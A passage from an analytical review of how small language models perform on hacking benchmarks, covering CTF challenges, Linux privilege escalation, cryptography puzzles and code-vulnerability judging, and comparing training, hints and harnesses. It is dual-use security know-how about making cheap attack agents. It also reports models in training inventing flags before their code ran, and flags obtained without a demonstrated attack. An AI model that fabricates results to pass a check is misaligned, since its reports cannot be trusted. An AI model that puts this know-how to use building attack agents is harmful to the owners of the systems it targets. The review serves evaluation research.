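E4B retains 65 percent of the 31B model's score on programming problems but only 22 percent on terminal work. The gap is also wider in odds, with the 31B model's odds of success about 6.5 times E4B's on terminal work and 3.7 times on programming problems. An agent at a terminal has to choose a sequence of actions and respond to the results, as it does in a CTF, so this supports the view that size matters, although a low score on installing or repairing software doesn't necessarily mean a low score on hacking. The mixture of experts also does worse than the 12B model on terminal work, despite having twice as many total parameters. Inactive parameters evidently help less with this kind of work than with programming problems.

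The table also shows how quickly results for small models go out of date. Gemma 4 E4B scored twice as high on terminal work as Gemma 3 27B, a previous-generation model with more than three times as many parameters. The Qwen3 models date from 2025, and a good 8B model from 2026 could well do better on the same CTFs without special training. Nordio and Lotto reported a score of 25 percent for E4B, but they used a different harness, so their result can't show whether it outperforms the Qwen3 models.

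### The distance to the best models

Qwen3-8B was compared with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model of early 2025, in the same harness. Without extra training, it captured 54 percent as many flags as Claude on InterCode-CTF, 4 percent as many on NYU CTF Bench and 17 percent as many on Cybench. Cyber-Zero training, which targeted this kind of task, raised these figures to 75, 34 and 33 percent. On the two benchmarks that go beyond school level, the trained model captured 12 flags to Claude's 35 (NYU CTF Bench) and four to Claude's 12 (Cybench).

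The trained 8B model was about 200 times cheaper per flag than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though. Zhuo and colleagues put the total cost of successful runs at 12 cents for the 8B model and $44.44 for Claude. These totals leave out failed runs, which an attacker would also have to pay for, and the small model failed on more than three quarters of the tasks. It would take an enormous number of failures to cancel out the price difference, but as antirez argues, cheap attempts are no use on a task that the model can never solve.

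In 2026, Milner and colleagues tested six of the strongest models then available, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The median model recovered the flag in 79 percent of InterCode-CTF challenges and 36 percent of Cybench challenges. The InterCode-CTF score is lower than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from a year earlier, probably because of the test setup. The agents used a different harness, in which one model plans and others carry out the plan, and any attempt that cost more than three dollars counted as a failure. Turtayev and colleagues already considered InterCode-CTF saturated in 2024, so these figures are not an upper limit on what the 2026 models can do. Measuring an 8B model's score against them would overstate how close it is to the best models.

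A captured flag also doesn't always show that the model attacked the target. Milner and colleagues checked the record of each run to see whether the agent had visibly attacked the target before the flag appeared. For the median model, it had done so for 64 percent of the flags on InterCode-CTF and 62 percent on Cybench. The other flags weren't necessarily obtained by cheating, because the agent sometimes opens a file that contains the flag or works out the answer in its reasoning without running anything. If about the same proportions applied to the strong models, they would have demonstrated an attack in about half of the InterCode-CTF challenges and a little over a fifth of the Cybench ones.

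The Qwen3 scores have not been checked for flags recovered without a demonstrated attack. Where this was checked, agents that recovered flags this way typically did not get far into the usual stages of a break-in. A small model that is good at reading files but bad at sustained attacks could get a larger share of its flags this way than a larger model does. Its score relative to the larger model's would then overstate how much of that model's attacking skill it has. Reused challenges can also inflate scores. In an experiment cited by Milner and colleagues, agents scored 14.4 percent on NYU CTF Bench and 6.3 percent on live competition challenges.

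## What small models lack: facts, tools or staying on task

A model that fails to capture a flag scores zero whether it didn't know the right technique, sent a command the harness couldn't read, or lost track of what it had already tried. *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (2026), a study of how to run agents more cheaply, sorts failures into five kinds: tool use, knowledge, following instructions, long inputs and planning. It adds that a model without the relevant knowledge may call the wrong tool or follow a poor plan, so what looks like a tool-use or planning failure can be caused by missing knowledge.

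Researchers can narrow down why a model fails by giving it one thing it might lack and measuring how much its score rises. But they usually change more than one thing at a time, and some of these experiments did not include a model under ten billion parameters.

### Hints from published solutions

If small models mainly lack facts, they should do much better when given them. Zhuo and colleagues ran six models on CTF-Dojo's 658 challenges, with and without hints. Each hint was a writeup of the same challenge with the flag removed, and they told the model to treat it as inspiration. The smallest model was Qwen3-14B, so the experiment provides no direct evidence about models under ten billion parameters.

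| Model | Solved without writeups | Solved with writeups | Extra challenges solved (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 12.9% | 21.1% | 54 |
| Qwen3-32B | 17.2% | 24.3% | 47 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 23.9% | 32.5% | 57 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 30.4% | 33.9% | 23 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.0% | 39.7% | 44 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 36.2% | 46.4% | 67 |

Apart from Qwen3-14B's larger gain in odds, the benefit of writeups doesn't clearly follow model strength. Qwen3-14B solved 64 percent more challenges with writeups and DeepSeek-V3 only 12 percent more, as would be expected if weaker models lacked more knowledge. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest model in the table, gained the most challenges. Writeups multiplied the odds of success by about 1.8 for Qwen3-14B and about 1.5 for Qwen3-32B, Qwen3-Coder and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

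The totals also understate how much the writeups helped, because Zhuo and colleagues found matching ones for only 150 of the 658 challenges. If results on the other challenges stayed the same, all 54 of Qwen3-14B's extra successes came from those 150, and its success rate on them rose by 36 percentage points. Under the same assumption, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rose by about 45 points. So both models were missing something the writeups contained.

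It is hard to say whether the models needed the facts in the writeups or the plans. A writeup might explain that a certain cipher fails when two messages share a key, and also list the steps in order. Zhuo and colleagues credit the writeups with both domain knowledge and reusable strategies. Researchers could test the two separately by giving one group of models only the name of the weakness and another group only the outline of the steps.

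Chacko and colleagues found that written instructions hardly helped Claude Sonnet 4.5 with hacking puzzles, which seems to conflict with these gains. The results probably differ because the instructions in that study were meant for reuse across many tasks, whereas a writeup explains how to solve the exact challenge the model is working on.

About half of Qwen3-14B's extra successes were in cryptography, where it went from solving about 32 of 228 challenges to about 59. In binary exploitation it went from three to eight of 163, and even Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved only 21 percent of that category with writeups. These scores may be low because such attacks are hard to carry out even for a model that knows the method, or because the writeups covered few of these challenges.

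Cryptography is probably the best evidence that facts matter, since a single published technique can be most of the solution. Liu and Ren (2026), in *KryptoPilot*, argue that agents fail at hard cryptography challenges partly because they lack precise knowledge of how to break ciphers. Their agent looks up this knowledge as it works, and it solved 26 of 33 cryptography challenges in live competitions. They conclude that such lookup is necessary. But their agent also controls the model's reasoning more tightly, so its success rate alone can't show how much the added knowledge helped.

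### A Python tool and practice using it

Muzsai, Imolai and Lukács (2025) tested a small model in *Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges*. They wrote a program called Random-Crypto that generates cryptography puzzles by choosing one of 50 types, drawing new keys and adding a short story. They set aside 50 puzzles for testing and gave each model eight attempts at each one, first without tools and then able to run Python code.

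Meta's Llama-3.1-8B solved one of the 50 puzzles without Python and five with it, raising its Pass@8 from 0.02 to 0.10. Python helps because breaking a cipher can take many exact calculations, which a short program does far more reliably than a model writing them out as text. Larger models also benefited, with Llama-3.1-70B going from two puzzles to nine, GPT-4.1 from 13 to 17, and OpenAI's o3 from 16 to 46. The tool made up for a weakness that models of every size share, and it did not bring the small model noticeably closer to the large ones.

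Some of these gains may come from a higher token limit rather than from Python. Models with the Python tool could write up to 8,192 tokens, twice the limit for models without it. The researchers say the lower limit cut off o3's reasoning, so part of its improvement probably came from the higher limit.

The researchers also tried adding hints, but the paper's text and figures conflict on the effect. According to the text, hints hurt small models like Llama-3.1-8B when they have a tool, because the hints prompt them to try every possibility with code that needs too much time or memory. In the figures, the 8B model solved seven puzzles with hints and the tool, two more than with the tool alone, while the 70B model fell from nine to six. Differences of two or three puzzles could easily be chance, so the experiment doesn't show that small models are bad at using hints. Wasteful code was a real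 problem, though. One program crashed its container by trying to build a list of every possible six-character string.

#### What the model learned from practice

Muzsai and colleagues then trained the 8B model using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. They used only easy puzzles, because on harder ones the model collected the small rewards for things like correct formatting without solving anything.

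At the start of training, the model often wrote valid code, then made up a flag without waiting for the code to run. Some of these programs would have produced the right flag, but the made-up flag had already ended the attempt. The researchers therefore penalized answers that came too soon after a tool call.

During training, the share of programs that ran without errors rose from about 39 to 56 percent, and the share of answers in the required format rose from about 40 to nearly 80 percent. The share of correctly formatted tool calls stayed at about 95 percent. So the model could already call the tool when training began, and it learned to write working code, wait for the result and report it properly.

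#### How much it improved

The size of the improvement is uncertain because two versions of the paper report different results. One reports that Pass@8 rose from 0.35 to 0.88 on the easy test puzzles alone, which fits a set of 17 with six solved before training and 15 after. The other reports a rise of 0.80, to a final score of 0.90, which implies a starting score of 0.10. Those figures fit the full set of 50 puzzles, with five solved before training and 45 after, and the starting score matches the earlier test of the untrained model with Python.

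However, the starting score of 0.35 must come from a different run or setup than the earlier test. According to the version that reports the 0.35, the untrained model solved each of about four easy puzzles in at least five of eight attempts. In the earlier test, it did that for only one of all 50 puzzles, or two with hints.

The versions also differ on whether the model needed hints during training. In one, a model trained without hints barely improved, solving seven of the 17 easy puzzles, up from six. In the other, the model trained without hints solved 44 of the 50, almost as many as the model trained with them.

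Both versions report a large gain from training with hints. If the training behind the larger figure also used only easy puzzles, at least 28 of the 45 puzzles the model solved were harder than any it had practiced on. This would make sense if the model had mostly learned general habits, such as waiting for output, that help with any cipher.

The trained model was still unreliable. Given eight attempts at each of the 50 puzzles, it solved 45 at least once, almost as many as o3. But it succeeded in at least five of the eight attempts on only seven puzzles, compared with 19 for o3.

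#### Results on other tests

Results on outside challenges were more modest. In the version with the smaller test set, the model solved three of eight picoCTF cryptography challenges after training, up from two. In the other version, models trained with hints solved 18 percent of 120 picoCTF challenges in eight attempts. The text gives the score before training as 10 percent, but the table implies 7. Training without hints raised the score by only about one point. The agent couldn't efficiently process the files that came with 95 of the challenges, which limited how much any training could help.

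The researchers also gave the model a 135-question cryptography quiz with four to eight options per question. Its Pass@8, the share of questions it answered correctly at least once in eight attempts, was about 4 percent before training and 19 percent after the most successful kind of training, which began with hints and later removed them. Random guessing would score between 66 and 90 percent. The researchers hadn't adapted the prompt, which still told the model to find a flag, so the quiz was probably measuring whether the model could cope with an unfamiliar format. The increase is therefore weak evidence of how much cryptography the model knows.

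### When a zero hides a skill

SWE-agent-LM-7B, the software engineering model, is a more extreme example of the same problem. Its score on InterCode-CTF rose from zero to 46.2 percent after Cyber-Zero training, but its history suggests that it already had skills that the initial score didn't reflect.

Its developers built it from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. If CTF-Dojo's labels are correct, Zhuo and colleagues also tested that original model, which scored 34.1 percent on InterCode-CTF before Cyber-Zero training and 47.3 percent after. The 32B versions followed a similar pattern.

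| Model | Before Cyber-Zero training | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 7B model | 34.1 | 47.3 | 13.2 |
| Software engineering version, 7B | 0 | 46.2 | 46.2 |
| Original 32B model | 68.1 | 71.4 | 3.3 |
| Software engineering version, 32B | 34.1 | 71.4 | 37.3 |

At each size, the original model and the software engineering model ended up with nearly identical scores. The original 7B model gained 13 points, which is a rough estimate of how much new hacking skill the training gave a 7B model. The 7B software engineering model gained 46 points, so by that estimate, about 33 of them came from recovering skill it had lost when its developers specialized it. At 32B, nearly all of the software engineering model's gain was recovered skill.

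Another explanation is that the software engineering training erased the hacking skills, and Cyber-Zero retaught them from scratch. Both models might then reach the same score because their size and the training data limit them equally. The 7B model's failure to follow basic instructions favors the first explanation.

Training the software engineering model on a few examples could help settle this. If it then recovered most of its score, it was probably missing only the format. A small amount of training seems to do little for a model that already follows the format. Qwen3-14B, trained on a tenth of the Cyber-Zero challenges, scored slightly below its untrained score on InterCode-CTF, which is 60.4 percent in a revised version of the paper and 55.0 percent in an earlier one.

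The zero result also only weakly supports Zhuo and colleagues' conclusion that software engineering skills don't carry over to hacking, because the model never got far enough to use those skills.

Small models have similar trouble outside security. *What Stops a Small Language Model From Driving a Database Agent* (2026) examined 2,100 failures that it attributed to the model. In the largest group, 36 percent, the model looked through the database and ran some queries but never filed a result. Lack of capability accounted for only 17 or 24 percent, depending on how failures that fit two categories are classified. A CTF harness would likewise give zero to an agent that found the flag but never submitted it.

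### More attempts or a divided task

Letting a small model try again can also help it. Nordio and Lotto compared simple retries with their own method, in which one copy of a model plans and a second copy carries out the plan. They used Gemma 4 E2B and E4B on school-level challenges, with both models compressed to about four bits per parameter to fit in less than six gigabytes of memory.

The divided method tended to overcomplicate simple problems, so the model first made an ordinary attempt, and the planner took over only if the model gave up. The results below show the share of tasks solved and the average number of tokens used per task.

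| Method | E2B solved | E2B tokens | E4B solved | E4B tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 14% | 2,420 | 25% | 2,525 |
| Two attempts | 20% | 4,799 | 31% | 5,262 |
| Three attempts | 22% | 7,136 | 35% | 7,941 |
| Four attempts | 23% | 9,400 | 38% | 10,875 |
| Five attempts | 25% | 11,815 | 41% | 13,473 |
| One attempt, then divided | 19% | 8,031 | 39% | 8,653 |

The 25 percent for E4B comes from the first of five runs, which was a slightly lucky one. The average was 23 percent.

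#### Does dividing the task help?

For E4B, dividing the task worked a little better than retrying with the same number of tokens. Judging by the scores for three and four attempts, retries using about 8,650 tokens would have solved roughly 36 percent of tasks, compared with 39 percent for the divided method. The percentages are consistent with a set of 81 tasks, which would make the advantage two or three tasks. The divided method's score varied from 36 to 41 percent over three runs, so the advantage is uncertain. For E2B, two ordinary attempts solved slightly more tasks than the divided method with about 60 percent of the tokens.

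Nordio and Lotto present the benefit as larger than this. The tasks that only the divided method solved make up 18.52 percent of all tasks and about 24 percent of those that the ordinary attempt failed. Their abstract wrongly gives 18.52 percent as the share of failed tasks that the method solved.

But the comparison is with a single ordinary attempt. When E4B had four more ordinary attempts at the tasks it had failed the first time, it solved about 21 percent of them. The figures therefore don't support the claim that the method solves tasks that repeated ordinary attempts can't.

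It is also unclear why the method helps. Nordio and Lotto designed it to stop long records of commands and outputs from confusing the model, but an ordinary attempt used only about 2,500 tokens on average, which is short unless their count leaves out the commands' output. Many attempts may have failed because the model gave up too early, in which case the planner would help mainly by making it continue. Nordio and Lotto want to check whether the option to give up makes their agents quit too soon.

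The researchers had to leave out several other small models, including 4B and 9B versions of Qwen 3.5, because when compressed to fit in six gigabytes they reasoned at ever greater length or got stuck in loops until they ran out of space. Compression may have been partly to blame, since the researchers based the exclusions on the compressed versions. The two Gemma models were the ones that could stay on task well enough to finish the benchmark, so their scores probably overstate what a typical small model can do on such a machine.

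#### Can attempts replace size?

Extra attempts can make up for a model's smaller size, but they take more computation. With five attempts, E2B solved 25 percent of the tasks, the same as E4B with one, but used 4.7 times as many tokens. Even if each E2B token needed only half as much computation, E2B would use more than twice as much in total.

Retrying doesn't close the gap between E2B and E4B, because E4B also improves with more attempts. E2B's average score for a single attempt is about 61 percent of E4B's, and the ratio is the same when both get five attempts. This counts against the procedure view's prediction that small models will largely catch up if they can keep trying. However, both models were still improving after five attempts, so the results don't show that any of the remaining tasks are impossible for them, as antirez's argument would suggest some are.

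Training helped Qwen3-14B more than a second attempt did on NYU CTF Bench. Zhuo and colleagues found that the model solved 2.0 percent of tasks with one attempt and 3.0 percent with two before Cyber-Zero training, and 7.7 percent and 9.6 percent after it.

Retries may be more valuable if something changes between them. While collecting data for CTF-Dojo, Zhuo and colleagues varied details of each challenge's environment, such as file locations and port numbers. Over four attempts, Qwen3-Coder solved 211 challenges with these variations and 169 without them, partly because some environments had setup errors that a new configuration could fix. Repeated failure in the same environment therefore doesn't always mean that the model lacks the skill.

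### Noticing a failure without recovering from it

The procedure view assumes that a model will correct its mistakes when it gets error messages. *Tiny Enough to Break In* (2026) tested a small model as the controller of a simulated attack and found that this often didn't happen. The surrounding software reliably detected when the model was repeating itself. But when the software reported that an approach had failed, the model frequently sent essentially the same command in different words. It also sometimes treated a failure as progress.

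The study concludes that the model's reasoning limited performance more than the software around it did. This fits Nordio and Lotto's experiment, in which dividing the task had a modest effect and a better harness did little for the weaker model. It also fits the size view, although the training results suggest that practice can correct at least some of these habits.

This weakness also affects models that are better at using a terminal. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (2026) tested agents on CTF challenges using Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with many security tools. Most of the agents could run the tools and gather basic information. They made most of their progress in the first 20 steps, then began repeating failed commands or starting over. Some got into the target machine with an ordinary account and searched for the flag without trying to gain administrator control. The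 agents also rarely saved intermediate results, so they had to redo work.

In that study, basic tool use and knowledge of the tools were not the main obstacles. Besides having trouble staying on task, small models may lack facts they need for hacking, but a model that fails early never reaches the point where a missing fact would matter. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026) found something similar on office tasks. Weaker models failed mostly at using tools and planning, so they rarely got far enough for a lack of common sense to be the main problem. One of them was asked to find customers in the "gold" loyalty tier and entered "gold" as a customer's ID number.

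The best-supported weaknesses of models under ten billion parameters are in following the harness's format, waiting for results and changing course after a failure. For example, an 8B model that invents a flag before its code has run will fail whether or not it knows how to break the cipher. Developers can fix much of the formatting problem through training. The strongest evidence that missing knowledge matters comes from larger models, which benefited a lot from writeups.

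The most useful next experiment would be to give writeups to a small model that has already had hacking training, such as the 8B version of Cyber-Zero. It fails for trivial reasons less often than it did before that training, so a large gain would suggest that it lacks knowledge or strategy. Giving it only the relevant facts, without the steps, would show which of the two it needs. Until someone does this, the fact that small models usually fail for other reasons is only weak evidence that hacking requires few rare facts.

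## Whether trained skills carry over to new weaknesses

Real machines have far more kinds of weakness than any training set can cover, so training a small model is much more useful to an attacker if its skills carry over to weaknesses it hasn't practiced on. Normann and colleagues tested this for privilege escalation by training a 4-billion-parameter model on ten kinds of weakness and withholding another. In their main test, the model succeeded in every run on the kinds it had trained on but in only two of ten runs on the withheld one.

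### Twelve ways to become administrator

The test scenarios come from *LLMs as Hackers* (Happe, Kaplan and Cito, 2023), a study of how well ordinary language models attack Linux machines without special techniques. Each of the 12 scenarios is a machine with one deliberate weakness. The agent starts with an ordinary account and has to gain access to root, the administrator account. Three scenarios involve careless passwords, such as one that root shares with the ordinary account. In three others, somebody left a password or key where the ordinary user can use it. Three involve programs that run with more privileges than they should, and two involve scheduled jobs that run as root and that the user can tamper with. The last involves Docker, which runs software in closed-off environments called containers.

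Small models did badly at first. *Enhancing Linux Privilege Escalation Attack Capabilities of Local LLM Agents* (Probst, Happe and Cito, 2026) cites earlier tests in which Llama 3 8B solved none of the 12 scenarios alone and two with a hint for each. GPT-4-turbo solved four without hints and eight with them, while a human tester solved nine and eleven. Two of the three scenarios that the human missed without hints were the ones where root had the same password as the ordinary account or used "root" as its password. In the paper's own tests, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, without help, solved only the shared-password scenario, which takes a single guess.

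Probst and colleagues then made these two models reason before each command and analyze each result, shortened the history the models had to read, and gave them a checklist of things to inspect and relevant passages from two public references on attack techniques. With all this help and a one-line hint about where to look, both models went from solving one scenario to solving eight. A scenario counted as solved if any of three runs succeeded.

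Neither the hints nor the techniques helped the small models much on their own. With hints alone, Llama 3.1 8B completed one more scenario and Qwen2.5 7B completed no more than before. Qwen often looked in the right place but never turned the hint into a useful command. GPT-4o went from five scenarios to eight with hints alone, so the small models needed much more help to reach the same score.

Probst and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle for local models is finding the weakness rather than exploiting it. Small models also had gaps in knowledge, and sometimes couldn't explain how to abuse a particular program even when the researchers asked directly. But in tests of each combination of techniques on Llama 3.1 8B, the techniques that made the model reflect on its results contributed most. This is consistent with the evidence from CTFs, where small models often fail before they reach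 a step that requires a fact they don't know.

General security training doesn't seem to fill the gap. WhiteRabbitNeo, a 7B model fine-tuned on security topics, solved one scenario without help, the same number as the general-purpose models. With the techniques and hints, it solved five scenarios and they solved eight, though frequent timeouts make its score hard to interpret.

There is less evidence about attacks on whole networks. *DefenderBench* (Zhang, Côté and colleagues, 2025) turns a network simulator into a text game in which the agent has up to 100 moves to take over as many machines as it can. The agent chooses among three kinds of move, such as connecting to another machine with a stolen password, and never has to write a working exploit. The paper reports that Llama 3.1 70B beats the 8B version by 14 points, and Llama 3.2 3B beats the 1B version by 12, on an overall score that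 also covers spotting phishing messages, answering quiz questions and repairing code. Because the score combines all these tasks, the gaps are weak evidence of how much worse smaller models are at attacking networks.

Probst and colleagues mention two more projects with small models. AutoAttacker's developers got no successful attacks from Llama 2 at 7 or 70 billion parameters, and blamed the 7B model's failures on missing attack knowledge and badly formatted actions. Hackphyr is a 7B model fine-tuned for network security, but it too was developed in a simulation with simplified actions. Normann and colleagues' model had to write real commands, so their study is a better test of whether trained skills carry over.

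### Keeping the answers out of the training

Normann and colleagues trained Qwen3 4B to produce PrivEsc-LLM 4B. For training, they wrote ten generators, each of which sets up machines with one kind of weakness and new usernames, passwords and file names every time. They removed from the generators any values that occur in the 12 test scenarios and scanned every training record for those values. They made every choice between versions of the model using a separate set of practice machines, with values that did not appear in training, rather than the test scenarios.

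The model first learned by imitating 2,000 successful attacks from DeepSeek V4 Flash, a much larger open model. It then trained with reinforcement learning, attacking generated machines and earning a reward for reading a secret file that only root can open.

These precautions prevent the model from memorizing test answers during its extra training. The original Qwen3 4B's training data may still have covered the scenarios, which Happe and colleagues described in 2023. But that would have helped the original model too, so it can't easily explain the improvement.

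The test scenarios are also mostly familiar in kind, despite the precautions. Ten of the 12 involve a kind of weakness that the generators cover, with different details. Another lets the ordinary user run any command as root without a password, which has no exact equivalent in the generators, but one of them grants the same privilege for a single program. Only the Docker scenario belongs to a kind that Normann and colleagues deliberately withheld.

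### What training achieved

Each model attempted each scenario ten times. A round is one model response, including all the commands in it. The main score is the share of the 120 runs that reached root within 20 rounds.

| Model | Extra training for this task | Success within 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | None | 100% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | None | 99.2% |
| PrivEsc-LLM 4B | Both stages | 93.3% |
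| Gemma 4 31B | None | 80.8% |
| Qwen3 4B | First stage only | 79.2% |
| Qwen3 14B | None | 51.7% |
| Qwen3 4B | None | 40.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | None | 30.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | None | 9.2% |

The first training stage added 38 points and the second added another 14. After both stages, the 4B model outperformed a model nearly eight times its size that had not had this training. Gains this large are hard to explain if performance depends mainly on model size.

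Size doesn't fully determine the ranking, even among the untrained models. Qwen3 4B beat Qwen3 8B, probably because the 4B model was a later, improved release. The 8B and 14B scores in the table come from runs where the models wrote out their reasoning first. Without reasoning, the scores fell to 20.0 and 27.5 percent. The 8B model's score was 60 percent of the 14B model's with reasoning and 73 percent without it, so the larger model gained more from reasoning.

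Progress in ordinary small models also explains much of the improvement over the earliest results. Untrained Qwen3 4B reached root in 41 percent of single runs, whereas Llama 3 8B had solved nothing without hints. Normann and colleagues used a different harness, but an older model, Llama 3.2 3B, still did badly in it. A better harness is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, although Llama 3.2 3B is also the smallest model compared.

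#### Instructions help the untrained model most

Normann and colleagues later repeated the test with three versions of the written instructions, running each one 240 times. The detailed version included guidance on how to proceed, while the minimal one described only the task, the agent's access and the condition for success.

| Model | Detailed instructions | Minimal instructions |
|---|---|---|
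| Qwen3 4B, untrained | 42.1% | 21.7% |
| PrivEsc-LLM 4B | 90.0% | 88.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 80.4% | 77.1% |

The untrained 4B model lost half its score without the guidance, while the other two lost very little. This result fits the training view and supports the idea that Chacko and colleagues found little benefit from instructions because their large model had already learned the procedures.

#### Speed, cost and the human tester

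After five rounds, PrivEsc-LLM 4B led Claude Opus 4.7, 78.3 percent to 66.7 percent. They were almost level by ten rounds, and Claude led after that. The small model's early lead is partly due to counting rounds instead of commands. In one successful run, it issued nine inspection commands in its first round. It had practiced on ten kinds of weakness and could check for many of them at once, while Claude had not practiced on them.

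The small model was also about 82 times cheaper per success, costing roughly a fifth of a cent compared with 17.6 cents. Training it took about $121 of rented computing time, and Normann and colleagues estimate that the savings would cover this after about 700 successful attacks. The $121 excludes the cost of collecting the examples and of all the versions they tried and discarded, so developing such a model from scratch would cost considerably more.

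PrivEsc-LLM 4B also scored higher than the human tester's 75 percent. But the human result comes from an earlier study with different conditions, and the model's training included the two kinds of password problem that the tester missed. The comparison shows that the model is reliable on this list of weaknesses, but it is poor evidence that the model is better than a professional at privilege escalation in general.

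### The withheld weakness

All eight of PrivEsc-LLM 4B's failures in the main test were in the Docker scenario. A user with permission to control Docker can use it to gain control of the whole machine, and the technique is publicly documented. PrivEsc-LLM 4B did this in two of ten runs within 20 rounds, and in three within 60. Untrained Gemma 4 31B did it in all ten.

On the other 11 scenarios, PrivEsc-LLM 4B did better than Gemma, succeeding in all 110 runs compared with Gemma's 87. Training made the small model more reliable than a much larger one on familiar weaknesses but left it far behind on the unfamiliar one. Its average of 93.3 percent therefore depends heavily on the mix of familiar and unfamiliar scenarios in the test. If half the scenarios had been as unfamiliar as Docker and the model had done equally badly on them, it would have scored 60 percent.

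The perfect record on the other 11 scenarios also slightly overstates the model's reliability. When Normann and colleagues repeated the test with the same detailed instructions, the model failed 24 of 240 runs. Only 20 of those 240 runs used the Docker scenario, so at least four failures occurred in other scenarios.

The model did succeed in all ten runs of the scenario that allowed the user to run any command as root, which had no exact equivalent in training. This is only weak evidence that skills carry over, because the scenario is closely related to one of the trained kinds and is among the easiest. In Probst and colleagues' tests without help, GPT-4o mini and WhiteRabbitNeo each solved this scenario and no other.

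#### Did the model lack knowledge?

Normann and colleagues' explanation is that the 4B model had not learned what it needed in its original training, and practice on other weaknesses would not teach it. Gemma's ten successes are consistent with this, since a larger model can store more knowledge.

The failed runs suggest a narrower gap, in which the model identified the opportunity but either lacked the knowledge to finish the attack or failed to detect that it was unfinished. In every failed run, the model identified that it had access to Docker and issued Docker commands. In most, it gained administrator control inside a container but not on the machine itself. It treated this as progress and kept starting containers and checking passwords. Only one failed run included a step toward the machine's own files.

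The model also probably had at least some of the necessary knowledge, since it succeeded in three of ten runs. The Docker scenario is therefore not one of the tasks that antirez thinks a weak model can never solve, and an attacker could gain a good deal by retrying. The size of that gain is unclear because only two of the ten runs succeeded within 20 rounds, so the true success rate within that limit could be anywhere from about 6 to 51 percent.

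Training may have contributed to this mistake. None of the ten practiced weaknesses requires an attacker to distinguish control of a container from control of the machine around it, so a model that learned to treat signs of administrator control as success would have been right throughout training but wrong here. The model should have been able to correct the mistake, because the harness kept the run going and the secret file remained out of reach. The procedure view relies on this kind of feedback, which wasn't enough in most runs.

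The comparison with Gemma doesn't isolate the effect of size either. Google trained Gemma on different data, and Gemma's reasoning mode was on during the test. PrivEsc-LLM 4B had also learned to write out its reasoning, by imitating DeepSeek V4 Flash, so reasoning mode probably doesn't explain the whole difference in results, but the original training data could. DeepSeek V3.2, which is far larger than Gemma, failed every run on three of the 12 scenarios, so a large model doesn't necessarily have the right knowledge or use it well.

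To test whether PrivEsc-LLM 4B lacks knowledge or misjudges its own progress, researchers could tell it that control of a container is not control of the machine, without explaining how to get from one to the other. If it then succeeded, it had mostly been misjudging its progress. If it also needed to be told the technique, the missing-knowledge explanation would be much stronger. The present result compares two models on one scenario. The difference between two and ten successes is too large to be chance, but nobody knows whether Docker is typical of weaknesses that a small model hasn't practiced. To find out, researchers could train ten versions of the model, leaving out a different kind of weakness each time.

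#### What carried over

Part of the routine of trying things and checking the results did carry over, which is consistent with the procedure view. The model inspected the machine, found the unfamiliar weakness and tried to use it, whereas Probst and colleagues' untrained models usually failed before that point. Training may therefore remove the obstacle they identified, finding the weakness, so that the next obstacle is knowing what to do with it.

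Training on Random-Crypto's cryptography puzzles also produced much smaller gains on outside challenges than on the practiced types. Both results best fit the training view.

If the 4B model really did lack the Docker technique, that would weaken one argument for the procedure view, which is that small models can still hack because the facts they need are common. The technique is fairly standard hacking knowledge, so a small model would be losing more than facts that appear in only a few documents.

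### Shortcuts learned in training

Both training stages showed signs that a small model can learn to succeed on its training machines in ways that don't carry over to other machines, even those with the same kinds of weakness.

In the first stage, Normann and colleagues trained one student model on examples from a teacher model that saw the solution in advance, and another on examples from the same teacher when it had to find the solution itself. The first student succeeded in 65.2 percent of runs on the separate practice machines, and the second in 73.2 percent. The researchers suggest that students learn more from the teacher's own exploration, including its dead ends and recoveries, than from a direct route to a solution the student can't see. Zhuo and colleagues' experiment with error-free training records is consistent with this explanation. But the teacher's reasoning mode was on only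 when it worked without the solution, so better reasoning in the examples could explain some of the difference.

In the second stage, Normann and colleagues tried several reward schemes, including one with a bonus for reaching root in fewer rounds. With this bonus, success on the separate practice machines rose to 90 percent, then fell to 75 percent by the end of training, while success on the training machines stayed high throughout. With a reward for success alone, the rate on the practice machines peaked at 88 percent and ended at 83. Each figure comes from 100 runs, so the smaller drop could be chance, but the larger one probably isn't.

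Their explanation is that the bonus favored short attacks, so the model gradually stopped producing the longer sequences in which it recovered from failed attempts. It seldom needed them on familiar machines, but it needed them more often on machines with different programs and passwords, and there it failed. The bonus also didn't penalize issuing many commands within one round, so an inefficient run could still look efficient. A bonus based on computing time worked better, and they used it for the final model.

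The training scores did not show this decline. High scores on practiced machines are therefore weak evidence of skill, even when the test involves the same kinds of weakness. The decline appeared on the separate practice machines only because their details were new. Those machines came from the same ten generators, so they couldn't test how the model would handle a new kind of weakness.

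## Finding vulnerabilities in source code

Finding a vulnerability can mean any of three tasks: judging whether a given piece of code is flawed, locating the files responsible for a flaw when told what kind of flaw it is, or discovering an unknown flaw somewhere in a whole codebase. News coverage often conflates these tasks. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reported that small open models "hunt the same cybersecurity bugs" as Claude Mythos Preview, but those models only judged code that a researcher had already isolated. Small models now do well at locating flaws if developers train them for it. They do much worse at judging code, and there is very little evidence about how well they discover unknown flaws.

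### Judging code that someone else has picked out

Fort gave eight models a function from the FreeBSD operating system containing a 17-year-old flaw that Anthropic had credited Mythos with finding and exploiting. He told the models that the function handled network data and that the sender controlled one of the lengths, then asked for a security assessment in a single call, without tools. All eight identified that the function could write past the end of its buffer.

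This was much easier than searching the roughly 35,000 files in FreeBSD's core for a function worth examining. None of the models of known size was small.

The same eight models gave conflicting answers about the OpenBSD flaw that antirez uses as his example. Fort gave gpt-oss-120b an A+ for explaining the whole flaw and gpt-oss-20b a C for identifying none of its parts. Qwen3 32B, which had done well on FreeBSD, got an F for calling the code safe. Results for large commercial models were just as uneven. According to The Decoder, the company Vidoc Security found that Claude Opus 4.6 reproduced the OpenBSD flaw in all three runs and GPT-5.4 in none.

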